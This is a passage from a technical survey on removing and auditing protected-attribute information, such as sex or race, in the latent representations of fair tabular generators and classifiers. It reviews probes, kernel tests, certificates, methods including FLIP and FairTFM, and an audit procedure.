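*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) notes that a conditional autoencoder should in principle make Z independent of S, but to enforce this it adds an adversary, a second network that tries to predict S from Z. Without further measures, Z can still encode S for several reasons. Louizos and colleagues also train Z to predict an outcome, which can bring back information about S if the outcome differs between groups. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) points out that the decoder receives S only as a simple category. If the relation between S and the columns is too complex for the decoder to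 model from that category, Z has to encode the rest. A flexible enough decoder could learn a separate mapping for each group, so this limit is more practical than theoretical.

Latent vectors can leak a lot of information about a protected attribute. On the Adult dataset, Moyer and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sex from their own model's latent vectors. It was 77.6% accurate, against 67.5% for always guessing the more common sex. Accuracy was 88.2% for the latent vectors of Louizos and colleagues' fair autoencoder, which gives the protected attribute to the decoder and adds a fairness penalty. Louizos and colleagues had found men and women practically indistinguishable in a two-dimensional plot of those vectors. On a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, the classifier did no better than the majority guess for either model.

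### How the decoder restores group differences

Making Z independent of S doesn't make the generated table fair. To create new applicants, a conditional autoencoder draws Z from a standard normal distribution and S in the original proportions. If Z records only whether applicants live in their group's more common district, the decoder places 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 in the north, as in the original table. The group difference is now in the decoder instead of Z. Setting S to 0 for every row would remove the difference, but the table would then describe only group 0.

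Because the decoder depends on S, a user can also change one person's group and see what else changes. If someone's sex changes in a record, for example, columns such as occupation and working hours may need adjusting too. Dahal and Kacker found that conditional autoencoders change more than necessary, because Z still contains the old value while the decoder receives the new one. Their method removes the old value from Z when the attribute is strongly related to other columns. In 8 of 11 tests that changed a single attribute, it produced more edits that were both realistic and close to the original record than conditional autoencoders and diffusion models did.

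Withholding S from the decoder as well does not solve the problem if proxies remain in Z. In the loan example, suppose an analyst deletes the coordinate that records the group but keeps district, and the decoder still outputs a group column. The decoder learned in training that 63% of southerners and 10% of northerners belong to group 1. If it draws the group column with these probabilities, the new table has the same 60-point difference in district between the groups as the original. If it also draws repayment from district alone, the groups' repayment rates differ by about 10 points. With more proxies in Z, the decoder can estimate the group more accurately, and the repayment gap moves back towards the original 30 points.

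## Testing a latent representation for protected information

Researchers usually test whether a latent representation Z reveals the protected attribute S by training a probe, a classifier that predicts S from Z. They freeze the encoder, encode records of real people whose groups they know, train the probe on some of the encoded records and score it on the rest. The score is a balanced accuracy or an AUC, and 0.5 means that the probe did no better than chance. A linear probe, usually logistic regression, predicts S from a weighted sum of the numbers in Z. Nonlinear probes, such as random forests and small neural networks, can also use interactions between these numbers.

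### From a probe's error to the largest parity gap

As an earlier section noted, the best possible probe's score limits the parity gap, because any yes-or-no rule on Z can also serve as a probe. Suppose a rule approves a share π₀ of group 0 and a smaller share π₁ of group 1. Guess "group 0" for everyone the rule approves and "group 1" for everyone it refuses. These guesses are wrong for the people in group 0 whom the rule refuses and the people in group 1 whom it approves, so the balanced error rate (BER) is

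BER = ½ [(1 − π₀) + π₁] = ½ [1 − (π₀ − π₁)].

The rule's parity gap, π₀ − π₁, is therefore 1 − 2 × BER. No rule can have a larger gap than the one that corresponds to the lowest possible error. The best probe is itself a yes-or-no rule, so some rule reaches that limit:

largest parity gap = 1 − 2 × (balanced error of the best possible probe).

For district in the loan table, this gives 1 − 2(0.2) = 0.6. The largest gap is also the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z.

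*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connects balanced error to the four-fifths rule. If a decision rule's approval ratio is 0.8 or lower, the difference in approval rates is at least π₁/4, where π₁ is group 1's approval rate, so some probe must have a balanced error of ½ − π₁/8 or less. This bound is 0.47 for the loan classifier from earlier sections, which approves 24% of group 1. For a lender who approves 1% of group 1, it is 0.499, which is practically impossible to distinguish from chance. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that the balanced error can be arbitrarily close to ½ however low the ratio is. A probe near chance is therefore evidence of a small difference in approval rates, but not of an acceptable ratio.

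Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, proved the limit on the parity gap and a similar limit for equalized odds. If the probe receives the true outcome as well as Z, its score sets an upper limit on the sum of the gaps between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates. In the loan table, district predicts group equally well among people who repay and people who don't, so each gap can reach 0.6 and their sum can reach 1.2.

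### Comparing the groups' latent vectors directly

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the two groups' latent vectors differ, without training a classifier. It requires a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that scores the similarity of two vectors. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly if the bandwidth σ is large. In words, the sample formula in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) is

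MMD² = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups).

If Z has the same distribution in both groups, two people from different groups are on average as similar as two from the same group, and MMD is zero. An MMD of zero guarantees that the distributions are the same only if the kernel is characteristic. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists the Gaussian kernel as characteristic and the linear kernel, which takes the dot product of two vectors, as an exception. With a linear kernel, MMD is zero whenever the groups have the same average vector, even if their distributions differ in other ways.

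Unlike balanced accuracy, MMD has no natural scale. If Z is +1 for northerners and −1 for southerners, the squared MMD in the loan table is 0.62 with σ = 1 but 0.014 with σ = 10, although the largest parity gap is 0.60 either way. Analysts therefore use a permutation test, which *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes. They shuffle the group labels many times, recompute MMD each time, and check whether the original value exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. If it doesn't, the groups may still differ, because a small sample can hide a difference. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin the analyst set in advance.

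The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also works for attributes with many values, such as age in years. *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) explains it as an MMD between two sets of pairs. One set contains each person's actual Z and S, and the other combines one person's Z with a random person's S. For n people, the usual estimate is

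HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²,

where K holds the similarities between every two latent vectors, L holds the similarities between the corresponding attributes, and H subtracts the averages. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) notes that zero means independence if both kernels are characteristic. With linear kernels, zero means only that no latent number is correlated with S.

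HSIC shrinks when one group is small. If there are two groups and the kernel for S is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² times the squared MMD, where p is one group's share of the population. If group 1 made up 3% of applicants instead of 30%, HSIC for district would be about 50 times smaller, but the largest parity gap would still be 0.60.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, proved that HSIC with linear kernels gives an upper bound on how much a linear classifier's average scores can differ between groups. On their trained models, this bound was 2.0 times the actual difference for Adult and 14.3 times for COMPAS, where the smallest group was 5% of the data. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers.

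### Mutual information

The mutual information between Z and S, written I(Z; S), is zero only if the two are independent, and it can't exceed the uncertainty about S itself (0.88 bits in the loan table). Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that a limit on mutual information also limits the parity gap of every decision rule on Z. A simple version follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. With I in bits,

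parity gap ≤ √( I · ln 2 / (2p(1 − p)) ).

District and group share 0.236 bits of information, which limits the gap to 0.62, close to the true maximum of 0.60. Even a value as small as 0.01 bits allows a gap of about 0.13.

The mutual information I is hard to estimate for a latent vector with 128 numbers. Subtracting a probe's average cross-entropy from the uncertainty about S gives a lower bound, but a weak probe makes this bound too low. Moyer and colleagues' upper bound, from the previous section, contains the entropy of a whole row given the group. This entropy is very hard to estimate for a table with many columns, so the bound is more useful for training an encoder than for testing one.

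*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no method valid for every distribution can establish, with high confidence, a lower bound on mutual information that grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size. This hardly matters for two groups, where mutual information never exceeds one bit, but it could matter for an attribute with very many values.

### Why a failed probe proves little

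Any one probe gives only a lower bound on what the best probe could achieve. An extreme case is the previous section's example in which the latent numbers for district and housing are each +1 or −1, and group 0 consists of the northern owners and southern renters. This pattern is known as exclusive-or. Both groups have the same average vector, so logistic regression gives every applicant the same score. The following table compares this pattern with the district example, using a bandwidth of 1 for the Gaussian kernel:

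| Measure | Value if Z and S are independent | District | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of logistic regression | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Squared MMD, linear kernel | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel for Z | 0 | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.24 bits | 1 bit |
| Balanced accuracy of the best probe | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Largest parity gap | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

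Even a linear decision rule can produce unequal outcomes when group membership follows the exclusive-or pattern. A lender who approves applicants only if their two numbers add up to more than 1 approves the northern owners, who are half of group 0, and nobody in group 1. The approval rates differ by 0.50, although logistic regression could not predict group membership from the same two numbers.

A probe can also fail because the encoder has adapted to it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder on tweets to predict sentiment while defeating a built-in probe for the tweet author's race. They inferred race from dialect. The built-in probe ended at 49.0% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%. A new probe with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same encoded tweets, reached 56.0%, and on tweets the encoder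 had never processed it reached 59.7%. Because the groups were equal in size, the new probe's accuracies correspond to possible parity gaps of 0.12 and 0.19.

Shkabrii and colleagues found a much larger difference between probes. Their method divides a latent vector into one part for prediction and another meant to hold the sensitive information, and it penalises HSIC between the first part and the protected attribute. They applied it to features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, with gender as the protected attribute. A linear probe predicted gender from the prediction part with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, depending on the task, while a neural network with two hidden layers reached 89% to 97%. With the Gaussian kernel they used, an HSIC of zero would mean independence, but training only reduced the dependence.

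On tabular data too, a neural network recovered more protected information than a linear probe. On Adult, the linear probe scored 60.5% and the neural network 78.5%, close to the 79.1% the network scored on an ordinary classifier's latent vectors. Shkabrii and colleagues' own classifier had a parity gap of only 0.01 on Adult, but another decision rule using the same latent vectors could have a gap of at least 0.57. On COMPAS, with four combinations of gender and age, the linear probe was at chance (25.3%) and the neural network reached 35.2%.

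More flexible probes aren't always more accurate. When Shkabrii and colleagues probed an ordinary classifier's representation of face images for race, the linear probe scored 69.4% and the neural network 68.2%. Running several kinds of probe and keeping the best result is therefore safer than relying on the most complex one.

### Certificates that cover every classifier

A certificate is an upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier that uses Z, including untested ones. The identity above would provide one if the best possible probe were known, but there is no general way to find that probe for a continuous latent space. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by restricting the encoder to a decision tree that sorts rows into a fixed number of cells and gives every row in a cell the same latent vector. The best probe then predicts, for each cell, whichever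 group has the larger share of its members there.

The true shares are unknown, so FARE estimates them from people whose data were not used to train the tree. It counts the people from each group in each cell and computes an upper confidence limit on how accurately anyone could guess a person's group there. It then averages these limits over the cells and adds a margin for uncertainty about how many people fall into each. The result is an upper limit b on the best balanced accuracy. With 95% confidence, no classifier that uses these vectors has a parity gap larger than 2b − 1, which is the certificate.

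If the encoder for the loan table output only the district, it would produce two cells. With all 1,000 applicants held out for testing, ordinary confidence limits on the two groups' shares in the north would give an upper bound of about 0.67 on the largest gap, which was measured as 0.60. More cells would preserve more information about each applicant, but each cell would contain fewer people, so the bound would be looser.

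FARE makes no assumption about the distribution of the data or the type of classifier, whereas some earlier certificates hold only if the data are a mixture of normal distributions, or only for one family of classifiers. It does assume that the held-out people are independent draws from the population in which the classifier will be used, and that their group labels are correct. The certificate also covers only classifiers that use nothing but the cell, so it no longer applies if a lender adds the applicant's postcode or if a decoder receives the group as well as Z.

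On a health dataset with age as the protected attribute, one classifier trained on FARE's vectors had an accuracy of 79.3% and a parity gap of 0.262, below the certified limit of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same vectors, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first, but all stayed below 0.391. The certified limits for other prediction tasks were much looser, and one was 0.73 although the classifier they tested had a gap of at most 0.20. The restriction reduced the best achievable accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points.

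This approach is hard to apply to commonly used generators. TVAE and TabSyn give nearly every row its own latent vector, so there are no cells in which to count people. Replacing their latent spaces with a few dozen cells would discard much of the detail that makes synthetic rows realistic.

### What the outcome already reveals

A probe that predicts the group from Z may be using only what Z reveals about the outcome. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, separate this from what Z adds among people with the same outcome. If β is the difference between the groups' outcome rates, a person who knows only the outcome can predict the group with an AUC of

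½ + |β| / 2.

In the loan table, |β| is 0.30 and the AUC is 0.65. Anyone with the repayment column can make this prediction, regardless of the encoder.

To measure what Z adds beyond the outcome, He and colleagues test the probe separately within each outcome class. District has an AUC of 0.80 both among applicants who repay and among those who don't. If Z added nothing, the AUC would be 0.5 within each class, and no probe could exceed 0.65 overall, even with access to the outcome. An overall AUC above 0.65 proves that Z adds information, but a lower one doesn't prove that Z adds nothing. For example, suppose half of each group repaid and a latent number were 1 for repayers in group 1 and non-repayers in group 0, and 0 for everyone else. The number alone would be unrelated to group, but together with the outcome it would reveal everyone's group.

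Linear erasure changes the latent vectors so that both groups have the same average vector. The main theorem shows that if outcome rates differ between the groups, linear erasure can't make these averages equal both overall and within each outcome class unless it also removes every linear signal about the outcome.

The loan table shows why. If the average of any weighted sum of the latent numbers depends only on the outcome, it is r for repayers and d for defaulters in both groups. The sum's overall average is then 0.6r + 0.4d in group 0 and 0.3r + 0.7d in group 1, a difference of 0.3(r − d). Erasure makes the two overall averages equal, so r must equal d, and the sum no longer separates repayers from defaulters. A similar proof applies when Z is fully independent of the group. This is the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to the latent space.

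Experiments by He and colleagues use images, not tables. One used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The outcome was a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two were strongly associated (β was about 0.77), so the diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.886. After linear erasure, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the estimate for patients without a collapsed lung is less certain. Two other tests gave no sign of this remaining information. Logistic regression on the data used to fit the erasure had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees, and the strongest attack on new images reached 0.804, below the AUC from the diagnosis alone.

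The choice between overall and within-class tests mattered less when the two attributes were less strongly associated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in a dataset of celebrity faces, the two tests' AUCs differed by about 0.003 on average after erasure, and by about 0.01 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The type of probe mattered far more. On new images, logistic regression had an average AUC of about 0.54 to 0.55, and the neural network attack 0.86 to 0.90. The theorem also applies to tabular data, but these experiments don't measure how much protected information remains after erasure in that setting.

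### An audit procedure for a tabular generator

These results suggest the following procedure for a data owner who wants to test a generator before release.

1. Test exactly what outsiders will receive. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained a language model that summarises hospital records to hide patients' race in one of its internal vectors. Probes on that vector fell to nearly chance, but race remained much easier to predict from another vector computed from the same text. With TVAE, the encoder's mean can reveal more than a random draw from its output. If only synthetic rows leave the building, or if the generator has no encoder, train the probes on the rows' other columns, because a decoder can restore group differences that are absent from Z.

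2. Set aside real people whose records played no part in training the generator or removing group information. Use one portion to train the probes, a second to choose among them and a third for the final score. Check the size of the smallest group in the third portion. With 60 people from group 1 and 140 from group 0, a balanced accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the parity gap calculated from it has a margin of about 12.

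3. Train at least a logistic regression, a tree-based model and a neural network. Run the same probes on the original columns to see how much group information was available to the encoder. Then add an artificial exclusive-or pattern to the latent vectors and check that at least one probe detects it. If none does, a score near chance on the real vectors means very little.

4. Convert the best balanced accuracy b into a possible parity gap, 2b − 1, and report it with its margin of error as a lower bound on the worst case. Add a permutation test of MMD or HSIC with a Gaussian kernel at several bandwidths. It may detect a difference that the probes missed.

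5. Repeat the tests within each outcome class, and report the AUC that the outcome alone makes possible. The overall result matters most for demographic parity, and the within-class results for equalized odds and for recipients who already have the outcome column.

6. Repeat everything for several training runs of the generator, and for combinations of protected attributes where the groups are large enough. If the owner has to guarantee a maximum gap to customers, no number of failed probes will be enough. That requires an encoder with a limited number of cells and a certificate like FARE's, calculated on people who resemble the customers' own applicants.

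## Removing protected information from the latent space

If probes can predict the group from a latent representation, the data owner can retrain the encoder with an extra loss term that penalizes encoding the group. Researchers developed the main versions of this term between 2013 and 2019, mostly to make classifiers fairer. A generator also needs a model that produces new latent vectors and a decoder that turns them into rows, and the decoder can put back group differences that the encoder removed.

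### Four additions to the loss

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replaced each person's record with a set of probabilities over K prototypes. A prototype is a typical record whose position the model learns, and the closer a person's record is to a prototype, the higher its probability. Their plan was for an impartial party to compute these probabilities and for companies to train classifiers on nothing else. The loss is

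loss = A_z · Σₖ |Mₖ⁰ − Mₖ¹| + A_x · Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² + A_y · Σₙ CE(yₙ, ŷₙ).

Mₖ⁰ and Mₖ¹ are the average probabilities of prototype k in the two groups, and x̂ₙ is person n's record rebuilt from the prototypes. CE is the cross-entropy between the true outcome and the prediction, and the three A's are weights. If the loan table had one prototype for the north and one for the south, the first sum would be |0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8| = 1.2, twice the largest parity gap.

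The classifier in this model weights each prototype's score by a person's probability of belonging to that prototype and adds the results, so a first term of zero gives both groups the same average score, but not necessarily the same approval rate. Suppose one prototype has a score of 1 and the other 0.2. If everyone in group 0 has a probability of 0.5 for each prototype, they all score 0.6. If half of group 1 belongs entirely to the first prototype and the other half entirely to the second, the group's average is also 0.6, but a lender with a cutoff of 0.5 approves all of group 0 and only half of group 1.

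Louizos and colleagues instead compared the groups' whole latent distributions, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their full model has a second latent layer. With one layer, the loss is

loss = E[−log p(x | Z, S)] + KL(q(Z | x, S) ‖ p(Z)) + α · E[−log q(Y | Z)] + λ · MMD²(Z₀, Z₁),

where Z₀ and Z₁ are the latent vectors of the two groups. The first two terms are those of a conditional autoencoder. The third trains Z to predict the outcome, because an encoder that discards everything related to S may also discard what predicts Y if the two are correlated. This brings back some information about the group, which the MMD term then penalises. An exact MMD compares every pair of people in a training batch, so they approximate it with 500 random features.

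Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained an encoder against a second network that tries to predict S from Z. Madras and colleagues built on this with the objective

min over encoder, classifier and decoder, max over adversary: α · L_class + β · L_rec + γ · (1 − e₀ − e₁).

L_class and L_rec are the classification and reconstruction losses, and e₀ and e₁ are the adversary's error rates in the two groups. If the adversary is the best possible probe, the expression in brackets equals the largest parity gap, which is 0.6 for district in the loan table.

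Edwards and Storkey had used the adversary's cross-entropy, which is a weaker signal when one group is small. If group 1 made up 3% of applicants instead of 30%, knowing the district would reduce the cross-entropy by 0.03 bits instead of 0.24.

Madras and colleagues also tested whether the encoder helps with predictions it was not trained for. They used insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (split at 70) as the protected attribute, and trained ordinary classifiers on Z to predict ten types of insurance claim. The gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates added up to 0.16 on average, compared with 0.26 for classifiers trained on the original columns. A separate neural network still predicted the age group from Z with 76.1% accuracy. Always guessing the larger group gave about 74%, and the same network reached 78.7% on the output of an encoder trained without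 a fairness term. The fairness term reduced MMD by a factor of 400 but only halved the network's advantage over guessing.

These methods remove one attribute for good. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, let the user decide later. Their encoder outputs an ordinary latent vector Z and a separate coordinate bⱼ for each protected attribute, and the loss is

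loss = E[−log p(x | Z, b)] + α · E[−log p(S | b)] + γ · KL(q(Z, b) ‖ q(Z) · Πⱼ q(bⱼ)) + KL(q(Z, b | x) ‖ p(Z, b)).

The α term trains each bⱼ to predict its own attribute, and the γ term penalises any dependence among the bⱼ and between the bⱼ and Z. A user can then delete the sex coordinate, the race coordinate, or both from a new person's representation without knowing that person's sex or race.

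The α and γ terms conflict when the protected attributes are correlated, since coordinates that predict two correlated attributes well can't be independent. Creager and colleagues encountered this problem with a table of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. They protected the share of Black residents, the income of Black residents and the share of residents who speak English poorly, and predicted violent crime. Their model was generally more accurate than other autoencoders at the same parity gap, but not for every combination of attributes.

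### Generating from cleaned latent vectors

Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and Heintz, in *Fair Latent Deep Generative Models (FLDGMs)* (2023), removed group information and generated data in separate steps. An autoencoder first learns to encode rows as vectors that contain little information about S. A GAN or a diffusion model then learns the distribution of these vectors, and the decoder converts newly generated vectors into rows. The second model needs no fairness term, and the owner can replace it without retraining the autoencoder. It can also be small. Their GAN for Adult had 0.22 million parameters, compared with 4.8 million for one that generates the columns directly.

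The autoencoder maximises

log p(x | Z, S) − α · V²(Z, S), with V²(Z, S) = ∫∫ |p(z, s) − p(z) p(s)|² dz ds.

V², which Ramachandranpillai and colleagues call distance correlation, is zero only if Z and S are independent. In the loan table, 56% of applicants are northerners in group 0, compared with the 43.4% expected under independence. Each of the four combinations of district and group differs from its expected share by 12.6 percentage points, so V² is 4 × 0.126² = 0.064. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose α = 7.

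On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, they trained a random forest on each synthetic table and tested it on real people:

| Training data | Demographic parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 0.180 | 0.807 |
| GAN without fairness controls (WGAN-GP) | 0.189 | 0.798 |
| FairGAN | 0.097 | 0.766 |
| DECAF, set to demographic parity | 0.001 | 0.672 |
| GAN on cleaned vectors | 0.000 | 0.762 |
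| Diffusion on cleaned vectors | 0.000 | 0.787 |

The figures for earlier methods come from the DECAF paper because DECAF's results are hard to reproduce. In another test, an attacker tried to guess people's sex from the forest's income predictions. The attacker scored 0.50 to 0.54 when the forest was trained on the synthetic data and 0.64 when it was trained on real data. This test covers only the final predictions, so sex may still be recoverable from the latent vectors or from the other synthetic columns.

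Tobias Hyrup and colleagues could not reproduce the reported parity gap of zero with a loss of only 0.02 in AUC in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025). When they compared the method with their own generator on four datasets, its AUC was on average 31% below that of real data.

### FLIP: altering TabSyn's autoencoder

FLIP, a generator by Hyrup and colleagues, aims to make all the other columns in the synthetic table independent of the protected attribute. In the loan table, that would mean equal shares of northerners and equal repayment rates in both groups. Because FLIP treats every column as a possible target, it also removes differences that some recipients may want to study.

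FLIP starts from TabSyn's transformer-based autoencoder and trains it in two phases. The first phase is mostly ordinary autoencoder training for accurate reconstruction. The training batches contain equal numbers from each group, and an extra term pushes the decoder to output each group equally often, so group 1's share of the loan table would rise from 30% towards 50%. The second phase uses the loss

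loss = D(original Z, current Z) + λ · D′(Z₀, Z₁).

D measures how far the latent vectors have moved since the first phase, which limits the damage to data quality. D′ falls as the groups' patterns of activation become more similar. FLIP measures that similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a version of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

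FLIP applies the loss to the latent vectors, the decoder's output and each finished column, because a penalty on the latent vectors alone would leave the decoder unchanged. After the second phase, a diffusion model learns to generate latent vectors like those the altered encoder produces.

This penalty does not guarantee independence, despite the paper's title, so the case for FLIP depends on its experiments. The usual HSIC test compares Z with S, whereas FLIP compares how the latent numbers vary together in each of the two groups. Suppose group 0's vectors cluster around (1, −1) and group 1's are their exact negatives, clustered around (−1, 1). The numbers vary together in the same way in both groups, so linear CKA is 1, its best value, yet a probe could identify everyone's group.

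FLIP's privacy guarantee also has a gap. The autoencoder is trained with the usual differentially private method, with extra protection for the smaller group, whose members appear more often in balanced batches (2.3 times as often in the loan table). Hyrup and colleagues argue that the diffusion model needs no such protection, because anything computed from a differentially private output is also private. But that rule covers only computations that don't reuse the original records, and the diffusion model trains on encodings of those records. They add the encoder's random noise to these encodings but don't set its size according to the privacy budget, ε. As described, the budget applies to the autoencoder, not the synthetic table.

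They tested FLIP on Adult, a Dutch census and ACS income data from Alabama and Utah, with sex as the protected attribute. Each dataset has roughly 16,000 to 44,000 rows. Their main measure is a classifier's balanced error when it predicts sex from the other synthetic columns. A generator can raise this error by filling in the sex column at random, so they added a measure that ignores that column. A classifier guesses each row's sex from the other columns, a clustering algorithm sorts the rows into two clusters, and the measure compares the two guessed groups' shares in each cluster. A value of 1 means the shares are equal. If the clusters in the loan table were north and south and the guesses matched the real groups, the value would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

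The comparison included PreFair, a private generator based on marginals and a causal model, and TabularARGN, which generates one column after another and adjusts only the outcome column for fairness. The table shows average changes relative to real data:

| Generator | Balanced error | Cluster balance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, ε = 3 | +68% | +21% | −10% |
| FLIP, no privacy noise | +67% | +27% | −10% |
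| PreFair, ε = 3 | +26% | +5% | −16% |
| PreFair, ε = 100 | +26% | +19% | −13% |
| TabularARGN, ε = 3 | +13% | +11% | −6% |
| TabularARGN, no privacy noise | +14% | +7% | −6% |
| TabFairGAN | +7% | −9% | −5% |
| FLDGM, diffusion or GAN on cleaned vectors | +49% | −66% | −31% |

FLIP removed the most information about sex, but much of it may remain. A 68% rise would increase the loan table's balanced error from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce the largest possible parity gap from 0.60 to 0.33. For TabFairGAN and FLDGM, balanced error rose while cluster balance fell, which suggests that some of their apparent fairness came from a randomised sex column.

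On the Adult dataset, both measures stopped improving at about λ = 4, while data quality kept falling at higher values. FLIP was fairer than the other generators when classifiers predicted marital status, relationship, age or working hours. The others mostly improved fairness when classifiers predicted income, the target they were designed for. Privacy noise made FLIP's fairness term less effective, especially at low λ.

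The generator also produced rows that list men as wives, which is expected once sex is unrelated to the relationship column. Hyrup and colleagues suggest that users could remove columns that determine the protected attribute. They also point out that when a deliberately altered table is compared with the original, the intended changes count as lost quality. But the fall in AUC on real people's data is still a loss for anyone who wants to predict the recorded outcomes.

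### FairTFM: a foundation model trained to hide the group

Tabular foundation models need a different approach because their users don't normally retrain them. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) found that TabPFN was more accurate than older classifiers but only moderately and inconsistently fairer. In one test on the Adult dataset, they left most women with long working hours out of the training data. TabPFN and a random forest were both 81% accurate, but the parity gap, averaged over race and sex, was 0.23 for TabPFN and 0.16 for the forest.

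*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Patrik Kenfack and colleagues, August 2026) introduces FairTFM, a model that learns to remove protected information during pretraining. FairTFM predicts a missing outcome and does not generate rows, so a lender could use it to assess applicants but not to produce a table for release.

Kenfack and colleagues trained a small TabPFN-style transformer on 300,000 artificial tables. In each table, they picked a column at random to serve as the protected attribute s, and the model had to predict both s and the outcome y for new rows from the transformer's embeddings. The loss is

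loss = CE(ŷ, y) + λ · CE(ŝ, s).

A gradient reversal layer sits between the transformer and the adversary, the part of the network that predicts s. The adversary still learns to predict s, but the layer flips the sign of the gradient passed back to the transformer, so the transformer learns to make s harder to predict. In effect, the transformer minimises CE(ŷ, y) − λ · CE(ŝ, s). This avoids training a new adversary for every table. After pretraining, a lender only has to mark the group column in its past records, and the model predicts repayment for new applicants without being given their groups.

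The main test used 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, made by combining five outcomes, eight states and three protected attributes (gender, race and age). Average results for some of the models were:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
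| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.107 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.025 |

FairTFM's three gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of TabPFN-2.5 and XGBoost, but its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. The smallest accuracy loss was 2% relative to XGBoost and 5% relative to TabPFN-2.5. Part of the loss comes from FairTFM's smaller network. On ten of the tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 was about as accurate as nanoTabPFN, a network of the same size trained without the fairness components, and its gaps were consistently smaller.

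At λ = 25, FairTFM's AUC is almost the same as logistic regression's, but its accuracy is four points lower. It ranks people about as well, so the lower accuracy comes from how it converts those rankings into yes-or-no predictions. If it predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone in some tasks, that would also explain part of the reduction in the gaps.

Kenfack and colleagues trained probes to predict the three protected attributes in the Alabama income data. The average AUC was 0.783 from the original columns, 0.746 from nanoTabPFN's embeddings and 0.542 from FairTFM's at λ = 25. They call the probes linear, but they used XGBoost, which can find nonlinear patterns, so the result is stronger evidence than a linear probe would give. They still tested only one type of probe on one state's data. At λ = 0.7, a probe predicted income from FairTFM's embeddings with an AUC of 0.805, close to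 the 0.823 from nanoTabPFN's.

### Why removal can fail

Adversarial training is unstable partly because an encoder can raise its adversary's error without removing any information about group. Suppose Z is +1 for northerners and −1 for southerners, and the adversary guesses "group 0" whenever Z is positive. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary's error rate rises from 20% to 80% in both groups and its score falls from 0.6 to −0.6, but Z predicts group as well as before. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the encoder can swap the signs back. Fully training the adversary after every change to the encoder would prevent this, but Ramachandranpillai and colleagues consider that infeasible in most situations, which is one reason they chose distance correlation. Madras and colleagues blame instability for their uneven results on the Adult dataset, and Creager and colleagues had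 to replace their adversary with a different estimate when they moved to face images.

Even when training goes smoothly, a different probe may recover protected information that the adversary could not. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes models whose built-in adversary became gradually worse at predicting the protected attributes during training. A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about them, though usually less when the adversarial penalty was stronger. The paper's explanation is that the adversary may be too simple, or the attributes may be correlated with what the model has to predict.

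Attackers can also try to reverse the removal. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019), doing so made sensitive attributes considerably easier to infer from adversarially trained representations. It helped less against encoders that also compressed their input, because they had discarded more information of every kind.

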